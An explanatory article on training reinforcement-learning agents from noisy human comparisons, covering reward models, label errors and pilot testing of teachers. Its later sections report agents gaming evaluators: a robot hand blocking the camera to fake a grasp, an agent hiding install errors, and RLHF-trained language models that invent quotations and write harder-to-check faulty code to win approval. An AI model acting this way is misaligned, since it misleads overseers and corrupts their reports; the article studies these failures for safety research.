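# Learning from noisy and inconsistent human feedback in deep reinforcement learning

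## How people teach a deep reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for each action and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. A programmer usually writes the rule that calculates the rewards. When nobody has a good rule, a person can judge the agent's behaviour instead, most often by watching two short videos of the agent and picking the one in which it does better.

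People who teach a deep reinforcement-learning agent sometimes press the wrong key, change their standards over an afternoon, contradict their colleagues, or see clips they cannot judge. Researchers therefore study which tasks people can supervise, how their errors affect the agent, and how well their guidance works as tasks grow harder. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and video games, where a known score lets researchers check what the agent learned.

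### Agent, policy, reward and return

The Hopper, a standard test case, is a simulated figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, and it moves only in a vertical plane. In the current version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the agent receives 11 numbers at every step, including the height of the torso and the angles and speeds of the joints. It then sets the torque at each of the three hinges. The policy is the rule that computes these torques from the 11 numbers, and here it is a neural network. A step lasts 0.008 seconds and an episode runs for at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

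The reward is the number that the agent receives for a single step. The programmed reward for hopping forward is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort (0.001 times the sum of the squared torques). A Hopper travelling at 2 metres per second with every torque at half strength receives a reward of 1 + 2 − 0.00075, or just under 3. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, so a full episode at that speed has a return of almost 3,000. Learning algorithms adjust the policy to raise the return, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight. A segment is a short stretch of an episode and has its own return.

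The Hopper's standard setup doesn't help someone who wants it to do a backflip. The reward gives no credit for rotation, and by default the episode ends as soon as the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a new reward. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and, more weakly, with backward motion and the work of the joints. The robot trained on this reward did flip. A second robot learned from a person who spent less than an hour answering about 900 questions of the form "which of these two clips is closer to a backflip?", and its flips looked better. Recognising a backflip was much easier than describing one in a reward.

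### Why the programmed reward may be missing or wrong

Designers mostly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error. In correspondence for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers behind eight publications all said they had adjusted weights or terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 92% of practitioners tune rewards manually and 89% report suboptimal rewards.

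When a reward is badly designed, an agent often scores highly for the wrong behaviour. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained the Walker, a simulated two-legged figure, on its benchmark's own reward. It reached the maximum score while walking on one leg, but used both legs when trained on 200 human comparisons instead.

Language models now write much reward code, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes their rewards as typically far better than human-written ones when judged by benchmark scores. The paper also shows that a policy can score well without behaving as intended. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of whom were also authors on the paper. The researchers then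 wrote two policies by hand that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Few people would call rocking in place walking, so the high scores point to a problem with the reward rather than the learning.

Describing the goal to a language model in more detail does not reliably produce a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. With an extremely detailed description of the goal, the model's reward was often no closer to the intended one than with no description at all.

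People can also convey a goal by demonstrating it, but nobody can show a one-legged body how to flip by setting three torques 125 times a second. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares giving feedback to sports coaching, where a coach improves athletes whom he or she could never match. The teacher, the person who gives the agent feedback, does not need to perform the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier survey by the same group, states that the teacher only has to judge behaviour accurately. Accurate judgement is still a lot to require of a teacher.

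### The training loop

The design that most later work follows comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Using a person's verdict directly as the reward would be hopeless, since an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. They put a second neural network, the reward model, between the teacher and the agent. It learns to predict the teacher's judgments and then scores all the behaviour that the teacher never sees. Three processes run side by side:

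1. The policy acts in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the return that the reward model predicts.
2. From time to time the software picks two segments, one to two seconds long, and shows them to the teacher as video clips. The teacher's answer is a comparison, and each recorded answer is a label.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the labels so far, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

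At the start both networks are random and the Hopper only flops about, but the teacher can still choose between clips because the Hopper rotates backward a little more in one than in another. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the teachers' screen, which had four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. The paid contractors in these experiments took three to five seconds per answer. For ordinary hopping, their instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, to break near-ties by height, and to judge only what they saw in the clip.

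Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels, and their software asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation to asking the most useful question, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The timing of the comparisons mattered more. In the simulated-robot tasks, a quarter of them came from the untrained policy, and the rest arrived throughout training at a falling rate. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead, the results were poor. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike and colleagues attribute this to the policy continuing to explore after the comparisons stop. It reaches situations on which the reward model has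 no feedback, the model sometimes predicts too much reward there, and the algorithm steers the policy towards those situations.

On eight simple simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, and the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. Each human-taught result comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little. The evidence that the method saves human effort is much stronger, since teachers saw less than 1% of what the agents did. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot needed about 70 hours of simulated experience.

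### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison contains no numbers, yet the policy needs a number at every step. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Let $\hat{R}_A$ be the predicted return of segment A, that is, the sum of the reward model's outputs over its steps, and $\hat{R}_B$ the same for segment B. The model assumes that the teacher prefers A with probability

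$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}_A}}{e^{\hat{R}_A} + e^{\hat{R}_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}_A - \hat{R}_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model predicts a return of 3 for Hopper clip A and 1 for clip B. Then $P(A \succ B) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7)$, or about 0.88. Equal returns give 0.5. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 103 and 101 also give 0.88. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Because the labels don't determine the overall level of the reward, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation.

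To fit the model, the algorithm changes the network's weights so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions match the labels:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

The sum runs over all labels. If the teacher chose A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. A tie sets both to one half, and "can't tell" answers are left out of the data. In the example, the label adds 0.13 to the loss if the teacher picks the clip with the higher predicted return, and 2.13 if the teacher picks the other one. The gradient with respect to the gap between the two returns is equal in size to the difference between the label and the prediction. It is 0.12 for the expected label, which widens the gap, and 0.88 for the surprising label, which narrows it. The surprising label's gradient is therefore more than seven times as large, which helps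 correct the model when it is wrong but does harm when the teacher chose the wrong clip by mistake.

Under the plain formula, errors become vanishingly rare as the gap between returns grows, but a tired person can hit the wrong key on even the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. For returns of 10 and 0, a contradictory label then adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, and the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap drops from nearly 1 to almost 0. This is a rough model of human error, and researchers have since proposed others. The Bradley–Terry assumption remains standard in 2026, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who use it, note that it can be limiting.

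### What PEBBLE changed

The 2017 agents learned only from fresh experience and then discarded it. Such algorithms cope well with a changing reward, but they need a great deal of simulation and more labels. PEBBLE, the method of Lee and colleagues, made two changes. Before the teacher gives any labels, the policy explores for a while, with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited (the logarithm of the distance to a near neighbour among them). The first clips then show a variety of movements that the teacher can judge, instead of random twitching. After that, PEBBLE stores every step in a replay buffer and learns from old steps repeatedly. The stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all of them after each update.

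On a four-legged walking task, recomputing the rewards improved performance greatly, and early exploration improved it further. With 1,400 comparisons on each of three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The comparisons in those tests came from a scripted teacher, a program that stands in for a person and labels clips using a known reward, and this one made no errors. The researchers also taught the Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons they made themselves. The 2017 method used 900, but nobody ran the two methods side by side on that task.

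Much later work builds on this code and design. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), for instance, extends PEBBLE to handle several teachers and tests the result against two other methods derived from PEBBLE. Many published results on faulty labels thus share one learning algorithm and a few simulated tasks, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

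### Four things that go by the name of noise

On most of the Atari games, human labels worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of labels from a scripted teacher, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested several possible reasons, including labelling errors and inconsistency between contractors. Researchers tend to call such things "noise", but the term covers at least four different problems that call for different remedies.

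A slip is a wrong answer from a teacher who knew the right one. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, imitates slips with a scripted teacher that reverses each answer with a probability of 10%. Errors that are equally likely on every label are called uniform noise, and the error rate is the share of labels that contradict a stated reference, such as a known reward. Enough additional labels will outweigh slips of this kind. With a realistic number of labels, however, slips still do harm, and PEBBLE and the 2017 method both often performed poorly with this teacher.

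Inconsistency means that one teacher gives conflicting answers to the same or an equivalent question. A person comparing a high flip that ends in a crooked landing with a low flip that ends in a clean one may well choose differently on Monday and on Tuesday. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency, which is even useful because a split verdict is a sign that two segments are close in value. The model also implies that errors are more common on close pairs. Errors whose probability depends on what the teacher is judging are called structured noise. Drift, a gradual change in the teacher's standard during training, is harder to handle because the early and late labels describe different goals.

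Teachers can disagree without any of them being wrong. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* largely agreed on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but agreed much less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). A single reward model trained on both raters' feedback would learn a compromise that neither asked for, and more labels would only make the estimate of that compromise more precise.

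Teachers also cannot answer some questions because the clip does not contain the information they need. The Hopper's programmed reward includes a penalty for effort, but torque is invisible on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed such penalties from their tasks. Missing information matters more when a robot touches people. One policy in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, and contact force is hard to see. A "can't tell" button helps only if the teacher notices that something is missing. Otherwise, careful teachers may all give the same wrong answer, and checking their consistency will not reveal the error.

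## Checking whether people can judge the task

More labels do not help when teachers cannot tell a good clip from a bad one. Anyone planning to collect thousands of comparisons should therefore first check whether people can judge the task. Most of the evidence on this comes from comparing human labels with a programmed reward, so its quality depends on how accurately that reward measures performance.

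### What a clip has to show

To judge a clip, a teacher has to see the relevant facts and enough of the situation to understand them. Good and bad behaviour must also look different within the clip's one or two seconds, and teachers must agree on what "better" means. The instructions that Christiano and colleagues wrote for their contractors show how much work this takes.

Some of what people need to judge a task isn't visible on screen. In one task, the agent had to keep a pendulum upright, and the instructions warned contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers because the pendulum was often out of view. A wider camera angle would fix that, but it would not show torque. Removing the torque penalties let people judge the robot tasks but also changed them, since nothing then discouraged the simulated robots from wasting effort. A real robot's motors heat up and wear out, so its owner would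 have to measure effort with a sensor.

A short clip of an Atari game often doesn't show what the game is about, so the instructions told contractors to play each game for five minutes before labelling.

Even a perfect judge cannot reliably compare clips that are too short to show which behavior is better. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, trained agents to steer a point through a maze to a goal. A scripted teacher that made no errors compared segments of 25 steps, and the results for some goals were poor or erratic. The researchers explain that the recorded data included few visits to one corner of the maze, and that many segments were too short to show whether the point was heading for the goal.

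A shared standard has to cover cases where reasonable people would disagree. In Reacher, where a robot arm should stay close to a target, the contractors' instructions were to prefer an arm that stayed at a medium distance throughout over one that was close for a while and far for a while. In Atari, a clip that showed the agent dying counted as bad play, but one that began after the death counted as average.

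In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) measured how much such guidance improves labelling. They first produced expert labels for 300 segments of a simulated car turning left across traffic. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 segments each under three conditions: with a task description only, with five worked examples and an explanation of each, and with the examples plus a filter. The filter mixed in items that the experts had already labelled and discarded work that fell below a set accuracy on them. Each addition made the labels more accurate, and with both the examples and the filter, the workers agreed with the experts 98% of the time. Some of that agreement comes from the filter itself, which removes work that departs from the experts' answers. The result still shows that people with no background in robotics can apply a standard that has been explained to them.

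### Recognising good behaviour and demonstrating it

Besides the backflip, which nobody could demonstrate, Christiano and colleagues taught two other behaviours they could recognise on sight. The Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, learned to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. In the driving game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them. The researchers considered it unclear how to write rewards for such behaviours, although OpenAI's hand-written reward did produce a backflip.

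A person may recognise a good backflip on sight but have no idea which of two earlier failed attempts came closer to one.

Conversely, people can perform a task yet give doubtful labels on it. In the Adroit pen task, a simulated robotic hand with 24 joints handles a pen. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) explains that researchers use Adroit to test whether agents can learn from recorded human demonstrations, so at least some people can evidently control the hand. Yang and colleagues checked human comparisons of clips from this task and found that most of the comparisons contradicted the programmed reward.

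Being good at a task may still help a teacher judge it, which was the reason for the five minutes of play. Christiano and colleagues did not test whether this practice improved the labels.

### Where human labels helped and where they failed

On the simulated-robot tasks, human labels were usually between 50% and 100% as useful as scripted labels. One of the researchers did the labelling for two of the eight tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, so the evidence about ordinary contractors comes from the other six.

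The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels clearly beat scripted ones. Contractors had instructions to judge the robot first on standing upright and to use its speed to the right only to break ties. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Much of the advantage of human labels therefore came from how the instructions were written.

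In Enduro, the agent scores by overtaking other cars. It rarely does this while driving at random, so at first it learns very little from the score or from scripted labels based on it. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they taught outperformed the same kind of learning algorithm trained on the true score. Treating every label that departed from the score as an error would have meant counting some of these helpful labels as mistakes.

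In Qbert, by contrast, human labels worked worse than scripted ones. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours and must avoid enemies and the edge. With scripted labels, the agent eventually performed almost as well as it did with the true score, but with human labels it never got past the first stage. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate, but they did not try longer ones.

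People can judge Qbert under other conditions. Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 crowd comparisons of the game, and agents trained on them scored about 11,300 on average, compared with 8,200 for scripted labels and 11,000 for the game's own score. These agents learned from a fixed set of recorded games, not from their own play, and the crowd labels came from the process with worked examples and filtering. Either difference could explain the improvement. The 2017 failure is a warning about a particular combination of clips, instructions and training, and doesn't show that people can't judge the game.

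A poor policy can also result from a reward model that cannot use the information the teachers based their judgments on. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared reward models trained on the same human labels for a four-legged robot in a maze. Agents averaged a score of 20 with a standard model, which scores each step separately, and 49 with a model that took account of earlier steps and gave some moments more weight. The same algorithm reached 59 with the programmed reward. They also taught the Hopper a double backflip with 300 comparisons. People can easily count the flips, but a model given only the current step cannot, and the agent trained with such a model failed to learn the trick.

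### Labels that contradict the programmed reward

Yang and colleagues examined two sets of human labels for the Adroit pen task. For the first set, people compared clips from human demonstrations. For the second, they compared clips from a dataset that also includes recordings of a policy trained to imitate those demonstrations. Judged against the programmed reward, 60% of the labels in the first set and 55% in the second were wrong. The researchers call the labels exceptionally noisy.

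Teachers who chose by tossing a coin would have an error rate of about 50%. Slips and confusion can push the rate towards 50%, but teachers will reliably exceed it only if they consistently prefer something that the reward ignores or penalises. A rate above 50% can also arise by chance. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) used labels from the same collection in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* and reported dataset sizes of 100 to 500 pairs. With 100 pairs, coin tosses would give an error rate of at least 60% about 3% of the time and at least 55% about 18% of the time. With 500 pairs, they would almost never give a rate of 60%.

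Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this much noise on a simulated four-legged robot by reversing a growing share of its scripted labels at random. As the share approached 50%, both methods they tested performed worse, and their own method lost much of its lead. They concluded that the quality of the human labels was the main limit on their results in the pen task.

The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. Randomly reversing labels at a rate of 50% destroys all the information in them, so no method can learn the reward from them. If the pen teachers followed their own standard, their labels contained plenty of information, but about a different goal. The test on the four-legged robot cannot distinguish random labels from labels that follow a different standard.

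The agents trained on the pen labels did not fail either. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second. Yuan and colleagues, using a different algorithm and the true reward, reached 78 and 83. These scores don't prove that the labels were good. For the pen tasks, Yang and colleagues added a term that pulls the policy towards copying the recorded actions, and copying competent demonstrations can earn a high score even if the labels are bad. Rajaram and colleagues also found that scores on Adroit varied widely between runs and differed little between methods, which makes them a poor guide to label quality.

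The pen task's reward may itself be a poor measure for comparing short clips. It is sparse, meaning most steps earn little or nothing, so two clips can easily have almost equal returns. A trivial difference then decides which answer counts as correct. Yang and colleagues report only the overall rates, without separating pairs with similar returns from pairs with clearly different ones.

### When the teacher is right and the reward is wrong

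A label that contradicts the reward is a mistake only if the reward captures what the teacher was supposed to judge. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's return as a guide for doubtful cases. In the kind of comparison the researchers illustrate, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

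This example doesn't show how often people's choices disagree with the reward. The study is also a poor source for estimating that rate, because volunteers saw the clips' returns and were asked to avoid ties. But any influence from the returns should have drawn them towards the higher-scoring clip, so it is unlikely that they chose the other one through carelessness.

Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between people and a scripted teacher on every task they checked. In their maze example, the person noticed which way the robot was heading and gave the correct label, while the script only added up the rewards and gave the wrong one. The people were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and also released the pen labels that Yang and colleagues later examined. If the same people labelled the pen clips, inexperience is unlikely to explain the high error rates.

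Crowd workers can also improve on a programmed reward. Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward with eight components for the left turn across traffic. Cars trained on it completed the turn 53% of the time, compared with 70% for cars trained on crowd labels. The advantage was specific to the left turn, since the averages over three driving scenarios were almost the same, at 70% and 71%.

In other tasks the programmed reward is a reasonable reference. Rajaram and colleagues point out that the Hopper's reward and the instructions to its labellers both emphasise speed and stability. They also reversed a random 40% of the human labels for the Walker, and on one dataset the correlation between their learned rewards and the programmed reward fell from 0.84 to 0.51. If the original labels had been random, reversing some would have left them random, so they must have contained real information about the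 programmed reward. Researchers should check that the instructions and the reward describe the same goal before treating an error rate as a measure of the teachers' ability.

### A pilot test before the main collection

The following pilot is a recommendation based on these results, but none of the studies ran it in this form. It needs about 100 pairs of clips and at least three teachers, who work independently using written instructions with a few worked examples. The clips should come from an untrained policy, a half-trained one and the best one available, because people may find some stages of training much easier to judge than others. The teachers should not see the clips' returns.

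1. Include about 20 pairs with known answers. Experts should settle these beforehand using everything they have, such as the full recording and sensor readings. Add a few more pairs in which the worse behaviour looks better.
2. Have every teacher label the whole set twice, on different days, with the pairs in a new order and the left and right clips swapped.
3. Offer "tie" and "can't tell" as separate answers, and ask for a short reason with every "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to use "can't tell" as little as possible. That saves money in the main collection, but in a pilot it hides the very thing the researcher needs to know.

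The 2017 contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, each teacher needs 10 to 17 minutes for 200 answers, plus time to write down reasons. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more of the 20 known pairs right. A score of 15 is therefore unlikely to come from guessing, though it still means a quarter of those answers were wrong.

| Pilot result | Likely cause | What to do |
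|---|---|---|
| Teachers get fewer than 15 of the 20 known pairs right | The clips don't show the difference, or the instructions are unclear | Change the clips or the instructions and repeat the pilot |
| A teacher gives conflicting answers on pairs that experts find clear | Too little context, or inattention | Try longer clips or a second camera view |
| Each teacher is consistent, but they disagree with one another | No shared standard | Settle the disputed cases in writing; if the split remains, the teachers may want different things |
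| "Can't tell" answers cluster on one kind of clip | A relevant fact is out of sight | Show the fact on screen, or measure it separately |
| Teachers agree with one another but contradict the programmed reward | The reward or the teachers are missing something | Watch the disputed clips before discarding either |

The Bradley–Terry model predicts conflicting answers on close pairs, so they are not a cause for concern. A high error rate against a programmed reward, such as the 60% for the pen task, is a reason to watch the clips and ask the teachers what they were looking for, but it is not enough to stop a project.

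The project should stop, at least in its current form, if teachers still do no better than guessing on the known pairs after the researcher has improved the clips and instructions. It should also stop if teachers confidently choose the worse behaviour whenever it looks better, because more labels would then train the agent to look good. In either case, the researcher can measure what the teachers cannot see directly, or narrow the task to what they can see.

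## Tasks where the teacher sees too little or can be misled

Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object using people's judgments of flat video. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for it. The two look alike on flat video, so the teachers approved. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) cite this case in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as an agent exploiting the limits of what its teachers could see.

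### Errors that favour the agent

Random errors would not have produced that result, because they average out over enough labels. Errors that always favour the same behaviour do more harm, even when they are rare.

Suppose a teacher never presses the wrong key by accident but always mistakes a robot hand in front of the object for a grasp. If, before training, the hand ends up there in 2% of clips, only about 4% of comparisons contain such a clip. The teacher's error rate is then at most about 4% at first, lower than that of a teacher who hits the wrong key 10% of the time. But the reward model learns to give that position a high reward, and the policy moves there increasingly often because it is much easier to reach than a real grasp. Eventually most clips show the hand in that position, and the teacher's new labels reinforce the reward model's error.

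The learning algorithm raises the predicted return in any way it can, and the easiest way is often to produce behaviour that the teacher overrates. The teacher may therefore make far more errors on the trained policy than were measured on an untrained one, for instance in a pilot test.

### Scoring a belief instead of the event

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when a teacher has only a partial view. They keep the Bradley–Terry model but change what goes into it. Let $s$ be everything that happened in a stretch of behaviour and $G(s)$ its true return. The teacher sees only an observation $o$, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, a probability for each course of events that might lie behind it. The teacher then compares segments by their apparent return:

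$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

A standard algorithm assumes that the teacher saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns the return as it appears to the teacher (up to a constant) and trains the policy that looks best to them.

The overestimation error of a stretch of behaviour is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the opposite case. Lang and colleagues average both errors over everything a policy does, compare the trained policy with the truly best one, and define two failures:

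- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, and a higher apparent return.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, and a lower true return. It gives up real value to make a good impression. The researchers compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

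Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. The paper also proves that at least one of the failures must occur whenever training settles on a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, provided that each course of events always produces the same observation. Such a policy must have a larger gap between apparent and true return than the best policy has, and that gap equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. So either overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation because the apparent return is higher too, or underestimation is lower, which is overjustification because the true return is lower.

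### A worked case: the missing error message

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The teacher sees only the log. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for a working CUDA installation, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the agent loses 1 more point, because the user would rather know.

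A suppressed failure and stopping after the drivers leave the same log, which shows only the drivers. The hidden failure has a true return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5 and stopping has a return of 1, so a teacher who considers them equally likely scores either one at the average, −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, hiding errors has an apparent return of (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 and a true return of (11 − 5) / 2 = 3.

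The table gives the average returns for this case and for one in which CUDA rarely works and the teacher is much more suspicious.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%: true return | Apparent return | CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%: true return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
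| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, the best policy logs its errors, but training selects the one that hides them, which is deceptive inflation. With these rewards, the incentive to hide errors disappears only if the teacher is more than five-sixths sure that a failure occurred when the log shows no errors.

In the 10% case, the teacher's suspicion leads to a problem called overjustification. The agent should stop, but stopping looks like hiding a failure. Training therefore favours an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure at least shows that the agent isn't hiding one. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated teacher in the CUDA example, the policies switched between hiding and logging exactly where their formula predicted.

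### When the blind spot is known

An algorithm that knew the teacher's belief could sometimes infer the true returns from the apparent ones, but not in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the teacher's answers reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. If the teacher thinks they are equally likely, a value of 10 for both fits the answers just as well as −10 for a success without suppression and 30 for a success with it. Further comparisons could not rule out the second pair of values, and an agent trained on that pair would suppress error messages every time.

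Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of all changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the teacher's belief, whatever the teacher sees. An algorithm given the teacher's exact belief found the best policy in three of four small simulations where the ordinary algorithm had failed. In the fourth, the 50% case in the table, the agent still hid its errors. The researchers attribute the success in the 10% case to luck, since the ambiguity was present there too.

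The theory assumes that the teacher assigns a probability to every possible course of events, averages the returns correctly and keeps the same belief throughout training, though that belief may be wildly wrong. Real people attend to a few features and may grow suspicious with experience. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic and expect real teachers to do no better. By contrast, a perfect reasoner who also knew the agent's policy would judge it correctly on average, and the problem would disappear. The theory also assumes that the agent can't tell the teacher what happened, but agents that write reports on their own work now can.

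### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

A proof that an incentive exists does not show how strongly it affects real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by giving language models two tasks where the researchers could check the answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

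Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
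|---|---|---|---|
| Story answers, scored by a reward model trained on judgments of this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story answers, scored by a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs that passed the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three. The evaluators also put in as much effort as before. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people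 far less often.

The story results have a serious weakness, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut each story to about a tenth of its typical length. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Chandna and colleagues gave the full text to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of this fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions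 cut short, but they did not retrain that model.

If a model cannot find the right answer and the network scoring it cannot check its answers, the model can improve its score only by arguing better. The story experiment is therefore good evidence about training with an extreme lack of information, and people in it did approve more wrong answers. But it is poor evidence that training misleads people when the model and its judge have the information they need. The corrected run suggests that learning to answer correctly can then be easier than learning to mislead. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

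### Is difficulty a fundamental limit?

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of learning from human feedback into tractable ones, which better methods could solve, and fundamental ones, which would take a different approach, though they describe the boundary as soft. They class partial views as tractable. The fundamental problems include the difficulty of judging hard tasks, even with perfect information and plenty of time, and the fact that people can be misled. They argue that better practice can reduce a fundamental problem, but that something other than human feedback has to make up for the rest.

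Giving evaluators more time does not always solve the problem. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed over half of the critical errors. However, the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' story questions came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. Those questions were hard to answer in three minutes but not beyond human ability, and most of the difficulty in that experiment came from limits on time and labor.

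There is stronger evidence for giving the teacher a better view of the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the buyer had seen whether the product met the stated requirement. A language model supplied both sets of training ratings, but the researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people. Satisfaction right after the conversation was nearly identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first assistant and 3.69 for the second. Once participants learned what they had bought, satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the first assistant and was 3.71 for the second. With the first assistant, 64% of participants regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the second.

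The outcomes shown during training were simulated and could contain mistakes, but it mattered more that the assistant's sales talk could not influence them. A second camera would serve the same purpose for the robot hand. Neither remedy helps with consequences that take years to appear or that nobody can simulate.

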